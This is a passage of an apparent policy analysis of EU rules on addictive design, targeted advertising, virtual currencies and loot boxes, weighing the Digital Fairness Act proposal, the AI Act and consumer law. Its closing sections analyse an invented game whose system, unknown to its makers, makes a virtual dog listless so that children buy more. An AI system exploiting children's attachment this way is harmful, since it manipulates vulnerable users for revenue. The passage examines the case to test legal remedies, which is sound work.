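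In its impact assessment, a study of the law's likely effects, the Commission preferred an option that included a wider ban on personalised advertisements that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. Article 12, on advertising, omits this important protection. For example, a shopping app could learn that an adult buys more after an argument with her partner, and show her advertisements at those times. Article 12 would not stop the app if it used no sensitive data. An authority could try Article 10 or the general rules on unfair practices, but would have to prove that the practice was likely to manipulate her or distort her decisions.

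The price rules leave a similar gap. One of the Kabam patents described earlier covers charging more to players who care less about the cost of items they enjoy. Article 13 would not prevent this for adult players who are not vulnerable.

*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a proposal that would require games to show the real-money price of items sold for a paid virtual currency. Games aimed at minors or known to attract them would have to turn these currencies off by default for minors, and only a parent could approve turning them on. The proposal would also ban loot boxes (mystery boxes) for minors.

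Consumer groups had asked for more. The *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) from BEUC, the European consumer organisation, called for a ban on paid loot boxes, paid virtual currencies and "pay-to-win" features, without limiting it to children. Showing the price in euros removes one source of confusion for adults, but it doesn't affect how a system times its offers.

### Addictive design and the KIDS Act

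According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create legal duties. The Digital Fairness Act would require platforms to let users turn addictive features off, Kitson reports in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (2026).

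An off switch suits a feature that people can name, such as a streak counter, but works less well for a nudge the system generates itself, because a company can't offer a switch for something it hasn't discovered. A switch for all personalisation would cover both, but users would also lose the recommendations they like. Gauthier and colleagues also found on X that turning off a personalised ranking doesn't undo all of its effects.

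The proposal has critics on both sides. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of it but argues that it leaves too much for users to do. Her objection is especially strong when users can't see the influence. She cites the estimate in the Commission's impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time.

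The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes the category of addictive design altogether. ITIF (2026) argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. It also objects to defining them by "compulsive" or "excessive" use, because an engrossing book could also fit that definition, and it expects enforcement to be arbitrary.

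Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that people use apps more than they want to, although their estimate doesn't identify which features are responsible. They didn't diagnose anyone with a disorder, so ITIF's objection to the word "addictive" doesn't refute their finding. ITIF has a stronger objection when it asks what counts as excessive. A regulator could answer by comparing people's use with limits they had set for themselves, which would also distinguish a book someone is glad to have finished from an hour of videos they regret.

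The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, so the text may change. The Act would allow the Commission itself to investigate widespread violations and fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. In cross-border cases, the maximum fine that national authorities can impose must be at least 4 per cent of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, of which €300 million comes from those countries, the Commission's maximum would be €120 million, while a national maximum could be as low as €12 million.

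### The listless dog under EU law

The invented game from the discussion of audits shows how these rules would work together. Its system makes a virtual dog listless for some children aged 8 to 12 because those children then buy more, and nobody at the company knows it does this.

| Rule | Status | Could it apply? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: manipulative techniques | In force | Possibly | Proving significant harm |
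| AI Act: exploiting vulnerabilities | In force | More easily, because the players are children | Proving significant harm |
| Digital Services Act: interfaces | In force | Probably not | A game without material from other users is unlikely to count as an online platform |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Probably | Showing that the dog's mood is likely to change purchases |
| Digital Fairness Act: interfaces | Proposed | Probably | Showing that the dog's mood is part of the interface |
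| Digital Fairness Act: targeted advertising | Proposed | To the choice of offers | Showing that an offer inside a game is an advertisement |
| Digital Fairness Act: virtual currencies | Proposed | Only if children buy blankets with virtual coins they have paid for | The rule covers how they pay, not the dog's mood |

The exploitation ban seems a good fit for the case of a child who buys a blanket because she is worried about a dog that doesn't exist. The European Commission notes that children easily become attached to AI agents. It is no defence that nobody designed the system to use that attachment, since it does so anyway.

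The main difficulty is proving significant harm. If 40,000 children each buy an extra blanket for €2, the company earns €80,000, but no child loses enough to make the harm significant. If 200 children each spend €300, the company earns only €60,000, yet an authority would have a much better case, particularly if those families are poor. It could also look for distress among children who think they are neglecting the dog. Average spending would reveal neither the heavy spending nor the distress, so the authority would need records on individual children.

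Consumer law requires less. Suppose the company had randomly varied the dog's mood for some children, and its logs showed that they bought something on 6 per cent of evenings after the dog was listless, compared with 3 per cent after it was cheerful. That would be good evidence that the nudge was likely to affect their decisions, even though a blanket cost only €2. The authority could argue that the practice was unfair under the existing Directive without waiting for the Digital Fairness Act.
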